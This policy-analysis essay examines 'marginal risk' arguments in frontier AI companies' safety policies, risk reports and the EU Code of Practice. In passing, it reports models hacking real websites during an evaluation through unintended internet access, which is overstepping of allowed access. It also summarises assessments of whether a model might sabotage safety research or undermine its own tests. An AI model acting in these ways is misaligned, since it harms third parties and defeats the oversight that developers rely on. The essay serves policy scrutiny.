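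That clause was an exception to a firm commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic says its old commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, but this overlooks the exception for rivals.

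The new policy restricts arguments from marginal risk mainly through procedure. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish

- what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

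If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must join the chief executive in approving the assessment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the published assessments as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the industry's risk too high. But these rules set no limit on the risk, whereas OpenAI's clause forbids a meaningful increase, although OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

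Some of Anthropic's commitments also depend on its competitors. These commitments, except the one about a single better safeguard, apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that can replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
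| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No specific commitment |

An argument from marginal risk is most tempting in the last row. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

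### Two kinds of "before AI"

Anthropic uses a pre-AI or early-AI baseline for two of its thresholds. For new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, it asks whether a model lets a well-funded team do what would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This threshold therefore does not loosen as rivals' models improve. For known weapons, however, the threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and the policy doesn't specify an alternative or date for comparison.

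For research on AI itself, one way to reach the threshold is for automation to double the rate of progress. Version 3.0 used the pace of 2018–2024 as the baseline, according to a history of the policy from Anthropic (2026). The current version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed, in each case without significant help from AI. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would with nine times the computing power, doubling the rate would fit two years of improvement into one, equivalent to 81 times (9 × 9) the computing power.

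In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely stop progress from slowing down. Suppose that yearly improvement would have fallen from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI tools, and that the tools keep it at 9-fold. Compared with progress without them, the tools have doubled the rate, because two successive 3-fold improvements make a 9-fold improvement. But progress is no faster than in the past, so the threshold isn't met.

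Fogel would have counted the difference, because he compared the economy of 1890 with what it would have been that year without railroads. Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration instead, and a steady trend is some evidence against that. Its threshold is reasonable for this purpose, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds to research.

### Whether anyone has used the clauses

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have used its clause by late summer 2026. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones go ahead, had not yet arisen. It also rated its absolute risks as low or very low in February and as low in August, so it had little need to argue from marginal risk.

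OpenAI moved in the opposite direction when *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability, which required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had earlier let a comparison with other open-weight models influence its release of gpt-oss, but the clause did not apply because OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below its danger threshold.

Outsiders might not notice if other developers relied on such comparisons, because the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon don't require an announcement. At Meta and Microsoft, and perhaps at Amazon, the comparison also helps determine whether a model counts as dangerous, so a rival's release could lead to weaker safeguards without anyone invoking a clause.

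### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a 2025 Code of Practice describes how they can comply. The Code treats security mitigations, such as protecting weights from theft, separately from safety mitigations, such as filters on what a model will do.

For security, Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing developers to compare a model with open-weight ones. For safety, they find it unclear whether the Code or the Act allows comparison with a competitor's model.

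It makes sense to treat stolen weights and weaker filters differently. Theft adds little risk if an equally capable model is already free to download, but weaker filters can increase both misuse and accidents even when such a model exists.

OpenAI's clause goes beyond what the Code clearly permits, because it covers safeguards in general and applies even if the rival's model is closed. A developer that weakened its filters in Europe because of a rival's model would be relying on an interpretation of the Code that regulators might reject. A voluntary policy does not settle what the law requires, and Anthropic states that it handles legal requirements in separate documents when they differ from its policy.

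### Arguments from earlier models

Developers also compare a new model with their own previous ones. Anthropic does this in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the combined risk of its models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might sabotage an organisation that uses it, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic argues that it had little reason to expect sabotage even before seeing test results, partly because of its experience with earlier models. It also argues that tests found no dangerous goals, that the model could not have undermined those tests, and that the model had only a limited ability to reason without leaving a readable record. Anthropic rates the risk as "very low but not negligible".

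Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It again uses experience with earlier models as evidence, this time that severe misalignment across many situations is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. (A misaligned model acts on aims that its developer did not intend.)

The safety of a few earlier models is weak evidence that a new one is safe. If ten similar models had all been safe, the chance that the next one is unsafe could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The argument that the new model is safe therefore has to rely mostly on tests of that model.

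The developer also has to know that the earlier models behaved well. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review, begun after the incidents at OpenAI.

#### What a pre-AI baseline would have shown

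Without modern AI, no AI system could sabotage a company's research, so the marginal risk of AI sabotage over a pre-AI baseline equals the absolute risk. Showing that a new model is similar to the previous one shows only that the risk has not risen much. The developer must also show that the previous model's absolute risk was low.

The choice of baseline also changes how large an improvement looks. Anthropic says Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that this improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the test has a post-AI baseline.

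Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were originally 1,000 problems and Anthropic removed 400 of them. Model 2 solves 62.8% of the remaining 600, or 377. If both newer models can also solve the 400 that Anthropic removed, Model 2 solves 777 of the original 1,000. That is 75 more than Mythos 5 solves, which is the gain from the upgrade. Compared with a world without AI models, the gain is all 777, which is how much of this work AI can now do.

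In Anthropic's February report, "absolute" risk means the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If Anthropic's practices led to 10 harmful incidents a year and those of two rivals led to 30 each, the absolute risk would be 30 incidents a year (three developers at 10 each), while the actual total would be 70. Under this definition, Anthropic can't excuse itself by pointing to careless rivals, but a low rating doesn't show that the world's total risk is low.

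### A checklist for claims of low marginal risk

A reader can ask seven questions about any published claim that a model adds little risk.

1. Which alternative is the baseline, and on what date was it available?
2. Who are the attackers or users, and what skills and resources do they have?
3. Were the safeguards on or off, for both the model and the alternative?
4. What evidence is there about the alternative's abilities, and about whether people would switch to it?
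5. How wide is the range of plausible results, and would the decision change within it?
6. How much has the risk risen since a fixed date, as well as since the previous model?
7. Does the estimate of the benefit use the same baseline as the estimate of the risk?

Anthropic's August report rates the risk from biological and chemical weapons as low but not negligible. This rating is for absolute risk, but it implies that marginal risk is low too, since a model cannot add more risk than the total. The details below come from thezvi's review.

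The baseline is partly out of date. One piece of evidence is an uplift of 1.42 from 2025 models, the same as Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task compared with internet search. Mythos 5 is much newer than those models, and if three later generations had each raised the success rate by a fifth, the uplift would now be about 2.5.

Anthropic does specify the type of attacker. It expects AI to add little to a well-resourced group's ability to make known weapons, because such a group could make them anyway, but thinks AI could help it make new kinds. The blogger objects that making a known weapon much easier still matters. The objection is fair, because more groups might then try to make one.

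Anthropic also describes its safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests. It disclosed that for almost a year, roughly 50,000 people working through a supplier of human feedback exchanged 133 million messages with its models without the biological classifiers. Its main concern was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere. An assessor who assumes that safeguards are always on will underestimate p₁.

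Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk it adds to that from other developers' systems. A comparison with internet search can't measure this, which would require testing those developers' models on the same tasks and some evidence about which models attackers would choose.

For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Its overall estimates range widely, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. If there are ten such groups, the low estimate is ten times the product of the three lowest figures, and the high estimate is ten times the product of the three highest.

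The high estimate is about 0.2% a year. According to Anthropic, a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and a new weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19 did. A 0.2% chance of that much harm would mean at least twice the expected damage of the 1% chance. A risk that Anthropic calls low could still justify very expensive precautions.

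Anthropic's publication rules handle cumulative change fairly well. The company has to publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A series of small upgrades without an analysis would eventually trigger this rule, because the baseline stays at the last model analysed. But the rule does not limit how far the risk may rise.

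In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test because developing and deploying AI keeps the company in a position to do useful things, and its August report again discusses the benefits of being a frontier company. The matching baseline for risk is a world in which Anthropic is not at the frontier. In that world, rivals could not train their models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their own research or learn from Anthropic's results. Anthropic recognises in the August report that it speeds up AI development elsewhere in all three ways, so the estimate should include any harm from that acceleration.
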